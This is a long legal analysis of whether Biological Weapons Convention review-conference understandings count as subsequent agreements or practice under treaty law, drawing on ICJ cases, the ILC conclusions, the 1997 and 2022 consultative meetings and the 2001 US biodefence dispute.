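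A conference can formally adopt a decision even when its parties disagree on the substance, as happened under the Convention on Biological Diversity in 2002. The parties were negotiating guiding principles on alien species that threaten ecosystems. After several attempts to reach agreement failed, the president of the conference proposed to adopt the text and record Australia's reservations in the report. Australia's representative replied that he could not accept the principles and that his formal objection stood. The president closed the debate and declared the decision adopted without a vote. Australia then questioned whether the adoption was lawful, and a footnote to the decision records that one representative had objected.

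The convention's secretariat asked the UN Legal Counsel for an opinion. According to Nolte, the Legal Counsel found that a formal objection by definition rules out consensus, and that the president had "clearly acted contrary to established practice". But the Legal Counsel considered the decision validly adopted, because Australia had not formally objected to the adoption or tried to nullify the decision once the president had declared it adopted. Australia rejected that view a few months later at a conference on wetlands.

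The procedural dispute does not matter for treaty interpretation, because Australia had openly rejected the decision's content. Even if the decision was valid, the parties had reached no agreement in substance. The Legal Counsel also accepted that a state may join a consensus while dissociating itself from all or part of the text. Japan did something similar at the Basel conference. It accepted the interpretation the others wanted, but had the report record that it did so only in that particular instance and otherwise supported a different method.

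A government that wanted to escape a BWC understanding would therefore be helped by a statement of this kind from the time of adoption. Without one, its silence in the plenary counts against it, though how much depends on what the adopted sentence says. If the sentence states what Article I prohibits, a delegation that disagreed had a strong reason to object and could easily have done so by using its veto. If the sentence only encourages states to consider something, a delegation may have kept quiet because it expected no consequences or was saving its objections for another paragraph.

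The International Court of Justice addressed the difference between a resolution and an agreement in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a case Australia brought against Japan. Japan had issued permits to kill whales for research, as the whaling convention allows. Australia and New Zealand relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, the body of the convention's member governments, to argue that lethal research was lawful only if other methods would not work. In paragraph 46 of its judgment, the Court said that such resolutions are non-binding recommendations, but that those adopted by consensus or a unanimous vote "may be relevant for the interpretation of the Convention".

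In paragraph 83 the Court gave two reasons for rejecting the argument. First, many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not be subsequent agreements. Second, the resolutions and guidelines adopted by consensus only called on states to take into account whether non-lethal methods could achieve the research objectives. They did not require that lethal methods be used only as a last resort. Japan lost the case on other grounds.

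### Absent states and later parties

Consensus is at best evidence that the delegations present agreed. Only 78 parties took part in the 1991 conference, and the Convention now has 189, so at least 111 of today's parties did not take part in the 1991 declaration as parties. Even in 2022, roughly a quarter of the parties did not attend. A strict reading of "agreement between the parties", requiring every party to agree, would disqualify every understanding the review conferences have adopted.

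Nolte looked for a solution to this problem in 2014. He doubted that joining a treaty means accepting in advance whatever the other parties may decide in a state's absence, so he thought an absent state must be able to express disagreement later. But he thought that good faith and the duty to cooperate within a treaty oblige it to do so as soon as circumstances allow. If it does not, the other parties may assume that it agrees. On this view, the conference decision is an incomplete common act, which the absent states complete by implicitly accepting it within a reasonable time.

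Nolte considered it less attractive to treat the decision and the later silence together as subsequent practice under Article 31(3)(b). The question of when silence amounts to acceptance arises mainly with subsequent practice. The choice between the two categories makes little difference to an interpreter of the BWC, because Article 31 gives subsequent agreements and subsequent practice the same status. The theory of the incomplete act does not appear in the Commission's final commentary on Conclusion 11, which does not address absent states, so the theory has only Nolte's own authority. The commentary does state that a decision must reflect agreement among all the parties.

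Nolte's solution fits the BWC reasonably well, because the final documents are public and any party that stayed away in 1991 had several chances to object at later conferences. Cost may explain why a small state sends nobody to a three-week meeting in Geneva, but it does not explain why that state never objected by letter in the decades since.

States that joined later had no duty to react to a decision before they became parties. One could argue that they accepted the Convention with the meaning it had acquired by then, but they ratified the treaty and nobody asked them to ratify the declarations. This difficulty remains only for the handful that have joined since 2016, because the others were already parties when a later conference repeated the decision. For those states, the argument depends on what they knew when they acceded and on their conduct since, and it would be stronger if the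 2027 conference reaffirmed the text.

### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this body of law in an advisory opinion on states' obligations in respect of climate change, which the General Assembly had requested. The opinion deals with the annual conferences of the parties to the climate treaties. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts treat them as weighty statements of the law.

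In paragraph 184, the Court identified two ways in which conference decisions can have legal effects. The treaty itself may give them that effect, as the Paris Agreement does when it requires parties to report on their climate plans in accordance with the conference's decisions. The BWC has no such clause. Decisions may also be subsequent agreements under Article 31(3)(a), to the extent that they "express agreement in substance between the parties" on the treaty's interpretation. On this second point the Court, which by then included Nolte as a judge, used the language of Conclusion 11 and cited its commentary.

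The Paris Agreement commits its parties to holding warming well below 2°C and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties recognised that the impacts of climate change would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C and resolved to pursue efforts towards the lower limit. In 2023 they resolved again to do so and encouraged one another to submit targets aligned with it. In paragraph 224, the Court held that these decisions expressed agreement in substance on Articles 2 and 4 and were therefore subsequent agreements. It concluded that 1.5°C was the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal".

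The Court did not go beyond the Commission in stating the law, but it arguably did in applying it. The commentary paragraph it cited requires either sufficient indications that the parties intended an interpretation or later practice that establishes one. In paragraph 224, the Court did not discuss what the parties intended, whether any state had reservations or who was absent. In Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), the lawyers Sebastián Rioseco and Tejas Rao complain that the Court never explained what "agreement in substance" means and gave only the temperature goal as an example. They also cite the criticism that the Court turned a promise to pursue efforts into a primary goal.

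In *Whaling* (2014), the Court read the verbs of consensus texts strictly and found no new requirement in them, but in its 2025 opinion it found an agreed interpretation in decisions whose verbs were "resolve" and "encourage". The two results can be reconciled because the Glasgow text uses words from the Paris Agreement and expresses a preference between two figures already in it, while Australia wanted a condition that the whaling convention did not contain. On that narrower reading, the opinion helps with BWC understandings that choose between possible meanings of a word in the treaty, but much less with those that add a new task.

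Other passages suggest that conference decisions can have effects that do not depend on Article 31(3)(a). Under paragraph 218, states that cooperate in good faith on climate finance and technology would take the conference's guidance into account. Columbia Law School points to paragraph 287, where the Court accepted that conference outcomes can inform the standard of care expected of a state, and to paragraph 288, on their possible role in showing customary law. All three paragraphs concern the climate regime. Article V of the BWC contains a narrower duty to cooperate in solving problems that arise under the Convention.

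The opinion may also change how delegations behave. Rioseco and Rao expect longer arguments over wording at conferences under many kinds of treaty, including disarmament treaties, and wonder whether states will start to add disclaimers that a text does not necessarily express agreement in substance. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, similarly warned that consensus may become harder to reach if parties must expect a court to treat non-binding decisions as subsequent agreements. This is a real danger at BWC conferences, where one delegation can block a text. But negotiators who know their words may count as an interpretation are also more likely to mean them, so a clear sentence adopted in 2027 would be better evidence of agreement than a similar one from 1991.

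### Three understandings under the test

**Agents harmful to plants and animals.** Article I does not mention whom or what a biological agent must harm. In the 1991 declaration, the parties specified that the prohibitions relate to agents and toxins "harmful to plants and animals, as well as humans". If a government stored spores of a wheat-killing fungus to ruin a neighbour's harvest, the declaration would contradict an argument by its lawyers that the drafters had only human disease in mind.

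The declaration was a common act, and in the statement the parties took a position only on the scope of Article I. Most of today's parties did not take part in 1991, but the parties repeated the point in 2006, when they declared that the article covers agents whether they affect humans, animals or plants. Neither the Commission nor Nolte mentions a state that has disagreed. The wording is specific enough to leave little room for private reservations. All four premises hold, though this relies partly on the silence of absent states.

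This is also an easy case. The ordinary meaning of "microbial or other biological agents" already covers a wheat fungus, so the parties had little to disagree about. The example shows that a BWC understanding can be a subsequent agreement, but it is weaker evidence about understandings that settled a question on which governments disagreed.

In 2006, under Article IV on national measures, the parties called upon states to support and encourage the development and adoption of codes of conduct, which are written ethical rules for people who work in the life sciences. Suppose a government has strict criminal laws but has never promoted a code, and a neighbour accuses it of violating Article IV as interpreted in 2006.

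Again there was a common act, and nothing suggests that any party opposed the idea. The accusation fails because the parties never took the position the neighbour attributes to them, that measures under Article IV are inadequate without a code. As in *Whaling*, they called on states to do something without requiring it.

A decision that obliges nobody can still record some agreement. The Commission discusses a decision under the tobacco control convention that lists fees and taxes as options that governments "could consider using" to pay for regulation. Governments don't have to adopt any of them, but in the Commission's view the parties implicitly agreed that the options are compatible with the treaty. By the same reasoning, the parties to the BWC have agreed that a government may promote a code of conduct without violating the Convention, including its duty under Article X not to hamper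 peaceful science. One could go further and argue that a call made under Article IV implies that prevention extends beyond criminal law to the habits of scientists. The climate opinion gives that argument some support, since the Court relied partly on a decision that merely encouraged states to act, but the argument would need a clearer text to carry much weight.

In the 2006 declaration, the parties also reminded states of a "legal obligation to facilitate" peaceful exchanges under Article X and called on them to review their national rules on transfers. A country might refuse to license the export of a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, to a vaccine laboratory abroad. The laboratory's government could then object that the refusal breaches Article X as the parties understood it in 2006.

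The sentence about a legal obligation satisfies every premise, but it only restates Article X and leaves open whether this refusal is lawful. The sentence about reviewing national rules is more relevant to the dispute, but governments did not agree on its substance. They have long disagreed over export controls, which some regard as a way to carry out Article III and others as an obstacle to the cooperation that Article X promises. Both sides could accept a call for consistency with the Convention because each believed that its own policy was the consistent one. The exporting and importing countries can therefore cite the sentence equally well to support their opposing positions on the refusal.

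## Subsequent practice by the parties

The parties adopt a final declaration together, but governments also show separately what they think a treaty requires, for instance when they pass a law, answer an accusation or protest against a neighbour's laboratory. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, such conduct counts as subsequent practice if it establishes that the parties agree on what the treaty means. If the parties all behaved as though an additional understanding governed them, it would matter much less whether the conference that adopted it had met every condition for a subsequent agreement. But it would be hard to argue that they had ever meant it as an interpretation if most of them ignored it.

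### Two kinds of practice

The International Law Commission accepts that many kinds of conduct can count as subsequent practice, including official statements at a diplomatic conference or in a legal dispute, court judgments, and laws that implement the treaty. Doing nothing can also count. But the party must be applying the treaty in good faith, so a manifest misapplication does not count. For example, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after it joined the BWC, but nobody could cite that programme as practice showing that Article I permits such programmes.

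Subsequent practice, unlike a subsequent agreement, involves no single common act, so an interpreter has to collect separate acts and show that together they amount to a common position. Evidence that fails to prove a subsequent agreement can still prove subsequent practice. When Canadian cattle farmers brought a claim against the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement, the American government argued that separate actions by the three member governments added up to a subsequent agreement. In 2008 the tribunal found too little evidence of an agreement, but held that the same material established subsequent practice.

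Conduct that does not show the agreement of all the parties can still serve as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32. One party's conduct is enough, and it need not be repeated. In the case about the island in the Chobe river, the International Court of Justice found support for its conclusions in an expert's report that one side had commissioned and kept as an internal document. But such evidence carries less weight than conduct that shows agreement. The tribunal in an investment case against Argentina said that the view of one state "does not make international law".

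Courts differ on how close to unanimity the parties must come. The European Court of Human Rights described a practice as "uniform and consistent" while acknowledging two possible exceptions. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was much stricter in a dispute over anti-dumping duties. It reasoned that even if 76 members had adopted the same method, this would only mean that many of the organization's members had taken a different approach from the United States. Because the BWC has 189 parties, the choice between these standards could decide whether any practice qualifies.

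### Whose conduct counts

Under Conclusion 5, practice may consist of any conduct of a party in applying the treaty, whether by its government, parliament or courts. The conduct of junior officials can also count if it is unequivocal and the government could be expected to know of it and has not contradicted it within a reasonable time. A customs office that regularly stopped shipments of fermenters on the ground that Article III required it would therefore create practice for its state.

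Private conduct does not by itself count as subsequent practice. When the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal considered how banks from both countries had behaved in settlement talks, it attributed the conduct of Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank, to Iran, but did not attribute the conduct of American commercial banks to the United States. By the same reasoning, a company that refuses to sell DNA to suspicious customers, or an AI company that blocks questions about pathogens, creates no practice under the BWC unless it is exercising public authority on a government's behalf. Statements by states outside the treaty and the opinions of independent experts do not count either. All of these can still help show what the parties themselves have done.

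### When silence counts as acceptance

Practice can establish agreement even if some parties do not act. Under Conclusion 10, silence may amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The idea goes back to the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, in which the International Court of Justice decided that a temple on the border between Cambodia and Thailand belonged to Cambodia. French officers had drawn a map placing the temple in Cambodia, and officials of Siam (now Thailand) had received the map in 1908 without objecting. The Court held that the circumstances had called for a reaction within a reasonable period, and that the Siamese authorities had acquiesced by not reacting.

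Later tribunals have been cautious about applying this rule. In *EC – Chicken Cuts* (2005), Brazil and Thailand challenged the duty that the European Communities charged on frozen salted chicken. A panel had relied on the Europeans' own customs practice, which no other WTO member had protested. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed that the lack of protest showed acceptance. It said that silence may count as acceptance if a state knew of a practice, for example because it had been notified or had taken part in a forum that discussed the practice, and still did not react. Access to a published judgment alone was not enough.

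Some parties to the BWC are more sceptical still. According to the UN General Assembly Sixth Committee's *Summary record of the 24th meeting* (2018), Iran's delegate argued that a state may stay silent for "diverse political considerations" without accepting anything, and that the test of whether circumstances call for a reaction is subjective. The criticism is fair because the Commission offers no threshold. But a state that sits in a review conference while others say what Article I means is in the kind of forum the Appellate Body had in mind. It is much harder to infer that a government accepts every other party's laws and laboratories from its failure to complain about them in writing.

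### Repeated understandings

The parties adopted the understanding on open-air release in 1991 and repeated it at four later conferences. This repetition has some legal value, because official statements about interpretation at a diplomatic conference can be practice. Under Conclusion 11, a conference decision may give rise to practice as well as embody an agreement.

Repetition is nevertheless weak evidence of how the parties apply the treaty. Old wording could be repeated without fresh thought, simply because nobody objected to it. Five declarations that open-air tests are unlawful do not show that any government has cancelled a test. Evidence that a defence ministry had rejected a proposed trial because of the 1991 understanding would be more persuasive than another repetition. Iran, again taking a restrictive view, told the Sixth Committee that a conference decision can contribute to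 practice only if it expressly records that states consented to it in applying the treaty.

### National laws and the 1540 matrix

National laws are better evidence because a government has to act to produce them. A panel under the North American trade agreement once refused to consider them, reasoning that a state may not use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. The International Law Commission rejects this reasoning. Consulting a state's law to see how the state understands its obligations is different from accepting that law as an excuse for a breach.

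If every party had made it a crime to produce biological weapons, this would show that they all regard criminal law as a suitable way to carry out Article IV, but not that they read the article as requiring it, since some may have chosen criminal law for reasons of their own. Different laws do not necessarily reflect different interpretations either. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the necessary measures depend on each party's circumstances and legal system, and the Commission accepts that states may apply a treaty differently because they agree that it leaves them a choice.

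Governments' stated reasons can show how they interpret the Convention. The European Union (2007) submitted a survey of its members' laws to a BWC meeting and recalled telling the 2006 review conference of the "need and obligation of all States Parties" to translate the Convention into national law, including penal measures. This is fairly clear evidence of how the EU's members read Article IV. Establishing an agreement of all the parties would require similar statements from many other governments, or their acceptance of this reading.

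Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, complicates the evidence further. It obliges all states, including those outside the BWC, to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A parliament that passed a law on biological weapons in 2008 may have been applying the resolution rather than the Convention. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (De Vries, 2023) found a clear increase in criminal legislation on biological weapons in the 18 years after the resolution. It also found that laws addressing these weapons in general differ from those that address them only in connection with terrorism. A law of the second type fits the resolution better than it fits Article IV, which is not limited to terrorists.

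The Security Council committee that oversees the resolution keeps a table for each UN member, known as the 1540 matrix, listing the measures that state has taken. The Commission treats the matrix as evidence for, and an assessment of, subsequent practice under the BWC, as far as it relates to the Convention's implementation. The matrices are valuable to an interpreter because few other sources cover so many countries in one format. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the information comes mainly from states' own reports, and the committee shares each updated table with the state and publishes it only with the state's consent. A government would therefore find it hard to disown the contents later.

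According to the same page, the committee does not use the matrices to measure compliance. An "X" in a field means that the committee has found evidence of a relevant measure, not that the state has met its obligation in full, and a blank means only that there is too little information. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2022) reported that the matrices recorded 50 per cent of the possible measures for biological weapons worldwide, against 61 per cent for nuclear and 58 per cent for chemical weapons. The absence of the other half does not show that governments disagree about those measures. Although the matrices are a good guide to which laws exist, they are little help in determining whether states passed those laws because they believed the BWC required them.

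### The consultations of 1997 and 2022

The best evidence that parties follow an understanding concerns Article V. The article requires parties to consult and cooperate, but it does not provide for a formal consultative meeting, set a deadline for one or specify who convenes it. The review conferences added these provisions, especially the third, in 1991, as the BioWeapons Prevention Project notes. A party sends its request for a meeting to the depositaries (Britain, Russia and the United States), which keep the treaty's official texts. They hold an informal meeting to settle the arrangements and must convene the formal one within 60 days of the request.

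Cuba was the first to use the procedure. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) recounts that Cuba discovered an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a crop pest, some weeks after an American fumigation plane had crossed the island on 21 October 1996. The plane belonged to an anti-narcotics programme and had permission to fly over on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. In April 1997 Cuba accused the United States of biological warfare. The Americans denied it and said the plane's spray tank had been carrying extra fuel. Cuba was not satisfied, and at the end of June it asked Russia, as a depositary, to call a formal meeting.

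About 80 parties met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997 under a British chairman, Ian Soutar, and heard statements from both sides, but did not settle the matter. The *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (1997) records that some parties thought holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult under Article V, while others thought the meeting had not had time to resolve everything. The parties invited further observations by 27 September and asked the chairman to consult with his six vice-chairmen and report by the end of the year. According to Think Global Health, the parties never agreed on what had happened, and only the procedural report became public.

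Russia made the second request in June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that American-funded laboratories there violated the Convention. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022), a working paper for the meeting, traced the legal basis of the projects to a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry. The depositaries held the informal meeting on 27 July and opened the formal one on 26 August, probably to keep to the 60-day limit. The parties did not elect a chairman until 5 September, when they reconvened to hear Russia's case.

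The Article V consultative meeting was closed to the public and has no summary records. Ukraine and the United States answered Russia over two days, and 42 parties then made statements. Delegations reached no consensus on the outcome. The US government's spokesman said in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022) that the US delegation had exposed Russian disinformation. Russia then became the first party to complain to the Security Council under Article VI, but the Council did not adopt its proposal for an investigation.

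The parties used the understandings as the standard for both meetings. In 1997 they noted that the consultation was "fully in conformity" with what the Third Review Conference had concluded about applying Article V. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022), which the parties adopted by consensus, repeats the sentence. UNODA also records that the Implementation Support Unit invited states to a meeting under Article V "and the Final Declarations" of the second and third conferences. The accused governments had good reason to challenge the procedure if they thought it had no standing, but they came and answered the charges. Britain called the Russian allegations unfounded, but its ambassador said that his country was "committed to following the process" (Liddle, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*, 2022).

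This practice is good evidence that the parties agree they may carry out their duty to consult through the 1991 procedure. Two meetings are a small sample, but nobody has requested any others, and the depositaries complied both times. It is less clear that the parties believed the law required them to use the procedure. Governments that need to meet have to choose a date and some rules, and a ready-made procedure is convenient whether or not it is binding. The parties evidently copied the 2022 sentence from 1997, so it is not entirely independent evidence. About half the parties stayed away in 2022, and the meeting did not criticise them, so it is difficult to argue that the practice obliges every party to attend.

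The meetings also did not clarify what the Convention prohibits. Cuba's complaint raised the question of whether insects are biological agents under Article I, but the published report does not answer it. The 1991 understanding on agents that harm plants does not settle the question either, because it specifies what an agent may harm but does not define an agent.

The parties disagreed more after the 2022 meeting than in its report. According to The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation*, Russia prevented the review conference that December from mentioning the consultation in its final document, but SIPRI reports that a UN General Assembly committee adopted a neutral paragraph about it without a vote. Russia objected to how the conference would describe the meeting, so its objection is not evidence that it rejects the procedure, which it had itself invoked. Even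 if Russia did now reject the procedure, the Commission considers that good faith prevents a party from simply disavowing a common interpretation on which others rely. A clear disavowal would reduce the value of later practice, but not the value of what the parties did in 1997 and 2022.

### Annual reports and the 2001 biodefence dispute

The parties have been much less diligent about another understanding under Article V, the annual exchange of information. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* describes the exchanges as largely unsuccessful because most parties have not submitted reports consistently. If the parties thought Article V required them to meet the annual deadline, one would expect them to accuse one another of breaches. Their tolerance suggests that many regard the reports as a political commitment, even though the 1991 declaration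 contains the firm verb "agrees".

The dispute over American biodefence in 2001 was more serious because it was about Article I. In early September the press revealed three secret projects, which the Acronym Institute summarises. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant from parts that anyone could buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to engineer a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already created. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, based on a Soviet model.

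The U.S. government defended the work as protective. The Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the department had not yet produced the anthrax strain and would not start until it had completed its legal reviews. She said the reviews so far indicated that the work would comply with the BWC. The plant in Nevada had made only harmless substitutes for biological agents. Its purpose was reportedly to find out how easily others could build such a plant and whether it could be detected.

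Critics' objections differed. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* reported that many experts thought the experiments violated the spirit of the Convention, if not its letter. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired a Federation of American Scientists working group on biological weapons, accepted the two Pentagon projects as prophylactic and defensive research, but treated the CIA's bomblet differently because it was a potential delivery system.

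Her distinction has a basis in the text. Article I permits agents and toxins that have a protective justification, but the clause on weapons and means of delivery contains no such exception. It bans those "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". A critic would argue that a copy of a Soviet germ bomb has a hostile design, whoever builds it. A defender would reply that the CIA designed its copy to measure a threat and never meant to use it. "Designed" can bear either meaning, but the defender's reading makes legality depend on an intention that other governments cannot check. In *United States biodefense, international law and the problem of intent*, Enemark asks whether such "threat assessment" projects might make biological attacks more likely.

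Other governments said very little in public. Under the test in *EC – Chicken Cuts*, the United States probably could not claim that they had accepted its reading of Article I. They learned of secret work from the press, without the kind of notification or discussion among the parties that would clearly have called for a response. According to the Acronym Institute, American allies also said privately that sympathy after the attacks of 11 September had kept them from expressing their consternation openly. This is an example of the political silence that Iran later described to the Sixth Committee.

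The American projects can therefore count at most as Article 32 practice, the conduct of one party that sincerely believed it was applying the treaty. Neither the projects nor the allies' private complaints establish an agreement on whether Article I allows a government to build a germ bomb for defensive research. The disagreement does not undermine the understandings on which kinds of agents the article covers, because neither side disputed them. The parties have never adopted an understanding on how much of a weapon a state may build for defensive purposes.

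## What legal effect an interpretive agreement has

An additional understanding adopted at a review conference can determine what the Convention, a binding treaty, requires, even though the understanding is not itself binding. Diplomats often describe the understandings as political commitments, which no state can violate in law, and they are right that a final declaration does not create obligations of its own. A government accused of ignoring an understanding can admit that all the parties agreed to it and reply that it was only a political commitment, but that reply does not settle whether the government has violated the Convention.

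### Four kinds of text

Arguments about the understandings often confuse four kinds of text. A legally binding instrument creates obligations, and a state that fails to perform them breaches international law. States also expect one another to keep a politically binding commitment, but breaking it is not in itself unlawful. In an authentic interpretation, the parties state what an existing obligation means. The rest of a conference document, such as thanks to the host country, has no legal role.

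| Kind of text | Example under the BWC | If a state disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding instrument | Article I, or an amendment for the states that accept it | The state breaches that instrument |
| Politically binding commitment | The annual exchange of information | Other governments may complain, but the omission alone breaches no law |
| Authentic interpretation | Article I covers agents harmful to plants (1991) | The state may breach Article I itself |
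| Text with no legal role | The observation that nobody had invoked Article VI (1991) | Nothing follows |

These categories apply to sentences rather than whole documents. The 1991 declaration contains examples of all but the first, so there is little point in asking whether the declaration as a whole is binding. A sentence can also belong to two categories. In 1991 the parties agreed that a formal consultative meeting should open within 60 days of a request. This was a political commitment about procedure, but arguably also an interpretation of how states should carry out their duty to consult under Article V.

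### How a non-binding agreement can settle a binding obligation

Under Conclusion 10 of the ILC Conclusions, an agreement on interpretation "may, but need not, be legally binding" for an interpreter to take it into account. The government in the earlier example, which stockpiles a wheat-killing fungus to ruin a neighbour's harvest, breaks the ban in Article I, which it accepted when it ratified the Convention. The 1991 declaration only helps an interpreter establish that "biological agents" in that article include agents of plant disease. Nobody has to prove that the declaration is binding, because nobody is accusing the government of violating it.

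An arbitral tribunal reasoned in much the same way in 1992, when the United States complained about the charges American airlines paid to use Heathrow airport. The two governments had a binding air services agreement and a later, less formal memorandum of understanding. As the Commission records, the tribunal accepted that the memorandum could be of real help in interpreting the agreement, but held that it created no separate rights or obligations. The United States could use the memorandum to show what the agreement required of Britain, but could not win merely by showing that Britain had departed from the memorandum.

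The word "understanding" does not prevent the BWC statements from counting as agreements on interpretation. The International Law Commission's draft of Article 31 referred to practice that establishes "the understanding of the parties". The conference that adopted the Vienna Convention changed the word to "agreement" only to emphasise that the understanding had to be a common one.

An interpretive agreement must give an article of the convention a meaning it can reasonably bear. If a review conference recommended that every state build a vaccine factory, and no article could reasonably be read to require this, the recommendation would not become an interpretation of the convention.

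Even then it might have a modest effect. In the whaling case, the International Court of Justice refused to read a new requirement into the whaling commission's resolutions. But it also held that the member governments had a duty to cooperate with the commission and "thus should give due regard" to its calls to assess non-lethal methods. Japan had little evidence that it had studied such methods, which counted against its research programme. The International Law Commission concludes more generally that a conference decision may have an effect in combination with a treaty's duty to cooperate.

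Article V requires the BWC parties to cooperate in solving problems that arise under the Convention. A government that had considered a relevant recommendation and could explain why it rejected it would be in a stronger position than one that had never considered it. The analogy with a treaty that has a standing commission is loose, though, because the BWC has no such body with which its parties must cooperate.

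### How much weight the parties' interpretation carries

Lawyers disagree about whether an interpreter may depart from an interpretation all the parties agree on. One school holds that because the parties made the treaty, their agreement more or less settles what it means. The International Law Commission seemed to lean this way in 1966, when it wrote that a subsequent agreement "must be read into the treaty". Several leading commentators, including Mark Villiger, have suggested that such agreements are binding. Switzerland's highest court has called the parties "masters of the treaty".

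The opposing view relies on the wording of Article 31(3), which requires an interpreter only to take the agreement into account. The Commission took this view in 2018. Conclusion 3 describes subsequent agreements as "authentic means of interpretation", and the Commission explained that it had avoided the more familiar "authentic interpretation" because many lawyers understand that phrase to mean a conclusive interpretation. It added that in its 1966 sentence it had not gone quite so far as to say that an agreement overrides every other means of interpretation.

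Courts in New Zealand, Hong Kong and Austria have likewise held that they need only take such agreements into account, while Germany's Federal Fiscal Court has assumed that they can have some binding effects. In *Renco v. Peru*, an investment dispute, the tribunal accepted that it had to consider any agreement between the two governments concerned, but held that interpretation was its task alone.

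Sir Humphrey Waldock, the Commission's rapporteur on the law of treaties in the 1960s, suggested a way to reconcile these positions. He thought consistent practice by all the parties would appear to be "decisive", at least if they regarded the interpretation as binding on them. Governments can make that intention explicit. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, an interpretation by the three governments' joint commission "shall be binding" on tribunals that hear investors' claims. The BWC has no such clause, and its review conferences have not generally claimed to issue binding interpretations. The understandings that qualify as subsequent agreements are therefore probably authoritative but not conclusive.

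In most disputes the two schools would reach the same result. For example, the ordinary meaning of "biological agents", the purpose of the Convention and the 1991 declaration all favour including a wheat fungus, so it does not matter which of them prevails. The choice between the schools matters when the treaty's wording conflicts with the parties' agreement. An interpreter who treats the agreement as one element among several could then reject it, at least in theory.

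An agreement's weight also depends on its content. Conclusion 9 gives clarity and specificity as the main criteria, and the Commission adds the agreement's date, the emphasis the parties gave it and the burden of proof. In *Chapman v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights saw an emerging consensus among European states on the special needs of minorities, but did not find it "sufficiently concrete" for guidance in a particular case. The 1991 statement on plants and animals would easily be concrete enough, but the parties' opinion that a "positive approach" to compliance is in everyone's interest would be too vague.

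The date an understanding was adopted is a less helpful criterion for the BWC. In a maritime dispute between Peru and Chile, the International Court of Justice gave more weight to practice close to the treaty's entry into force, so the understandings of 1980 would count for more than those of 2016. But Article XII of the BWC requires review conferences to take account of new science, so the parties presumably expected later conferences to be at least as good a guide to the Convention's meaning as the first.

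States' conduct after the conference also matters. The Commission notes that states' failure to implement a subsequent agreement may suggest that it lacks weight. Practice that conflicts with the decision may even indicate that they never regarded it as an agreement on interpretation. The risk is greater for understandings on implementation, which many governments neglect, than for definitions, which a government can follow simply by not building a weapon.

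### What governments and scholars say about the BWC

Governments have practical reasons to prefer the label "politically binding". A government does not normally need its parliament's approval to accept a political text, and a delegation can join a consensus on the last night of a conference without checking every sentence against its national law. The label also reassures delegations that would otherwise block the text. The label is good evidence that governments did not mean to create new obligations, but weaker evidence that they did not mean to interpret existing ones.

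The Commission quotes a 1987 article on arms control review conferences in which B. M. Carnahan made this distinction. Carnahan wrote that the conferences' declarations are "not legally binding in and of themselves" but may have "juridical significance", especially as authoritative interpretations. The Commission also cites D. H. Joyner's 2011 book on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for the view that conference decisions can embody subsequent agreements. Neither view contradicts the governments that call BWC declarations politically binding, provided those governments mean the declarations themselves and not Article I.

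Nicholas Sims, the historian of the Convention, is more interested in how the treaty develops. In a passage that Revill and colleagues reproduce, he describes the conferences as formulating "extended understandings" and "putting flesh on the bare bones of the Convention text". These phrases could refer to explaining existing duties or adding new ones. But Sims also writes of drawing out the "latent potential" of particular articles, which implies that the content was there from the start. A lawyer defending an understanding as an interpretation would make a similar argument.

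The final documents also contain a section of decisions and recommendations about future work. Graham Pearson, another close observer of the Convention, argued in 2012 that this section deserved "equal weight" with the article-by-article declaration. He has a good case if weight means practical importance. Revill and colleagues point out that the Implementation Support Unit would cease to exist if the parties did not renew its mandate. But the two sections differ in legal effect. A decision to pay for staff does not interpret any article. It takes effect when the parties adopt it and expires with the mandate, whereas an understanding about the scope of Article I can remain relevant for as long as the article does.

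Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, argues for a much larger change in the law. Article I bans only agents that have "no justification" for peaceful purposes, so in Raxter's view a state could defend almost any acquisition by citing even a minor justification. Raxter contends that state practice on laboratory safety and security, and a reading that lets the treaty's meaning evolve, have changed what Article I means.

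The argument that a treaty term's meaning can evolve has legal support. The International Court of Justice held in 2009 that the meaning of "comercio" in a river treaty of 1858 could change over time, because the word was generic and the parties had made the treaty for a very long period. The argument's evidence from practice is weaker. A government may regulate high-security laboratories to prevent accidents rather than to apply Article I, and its rules do not show that all 189 parties have agreed on a stricter test of justification. A sentence stating that test in a final declaration would be much better evidence.

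### The annual reports as a political commitment

The annual exchange of information is the standard example of a politically binding measure. Revill and colleagues trace its design partly to the confidence- and security-building measures that European and North American states were negotiating in the 1980s. Those states adopted the measures in Stockholm in September 1986, while the Second Review Conference was meeting in Geneva, and explicitly called them politically binding. The BWC parties were thus working from a model that had deliberately not been made legally binding.

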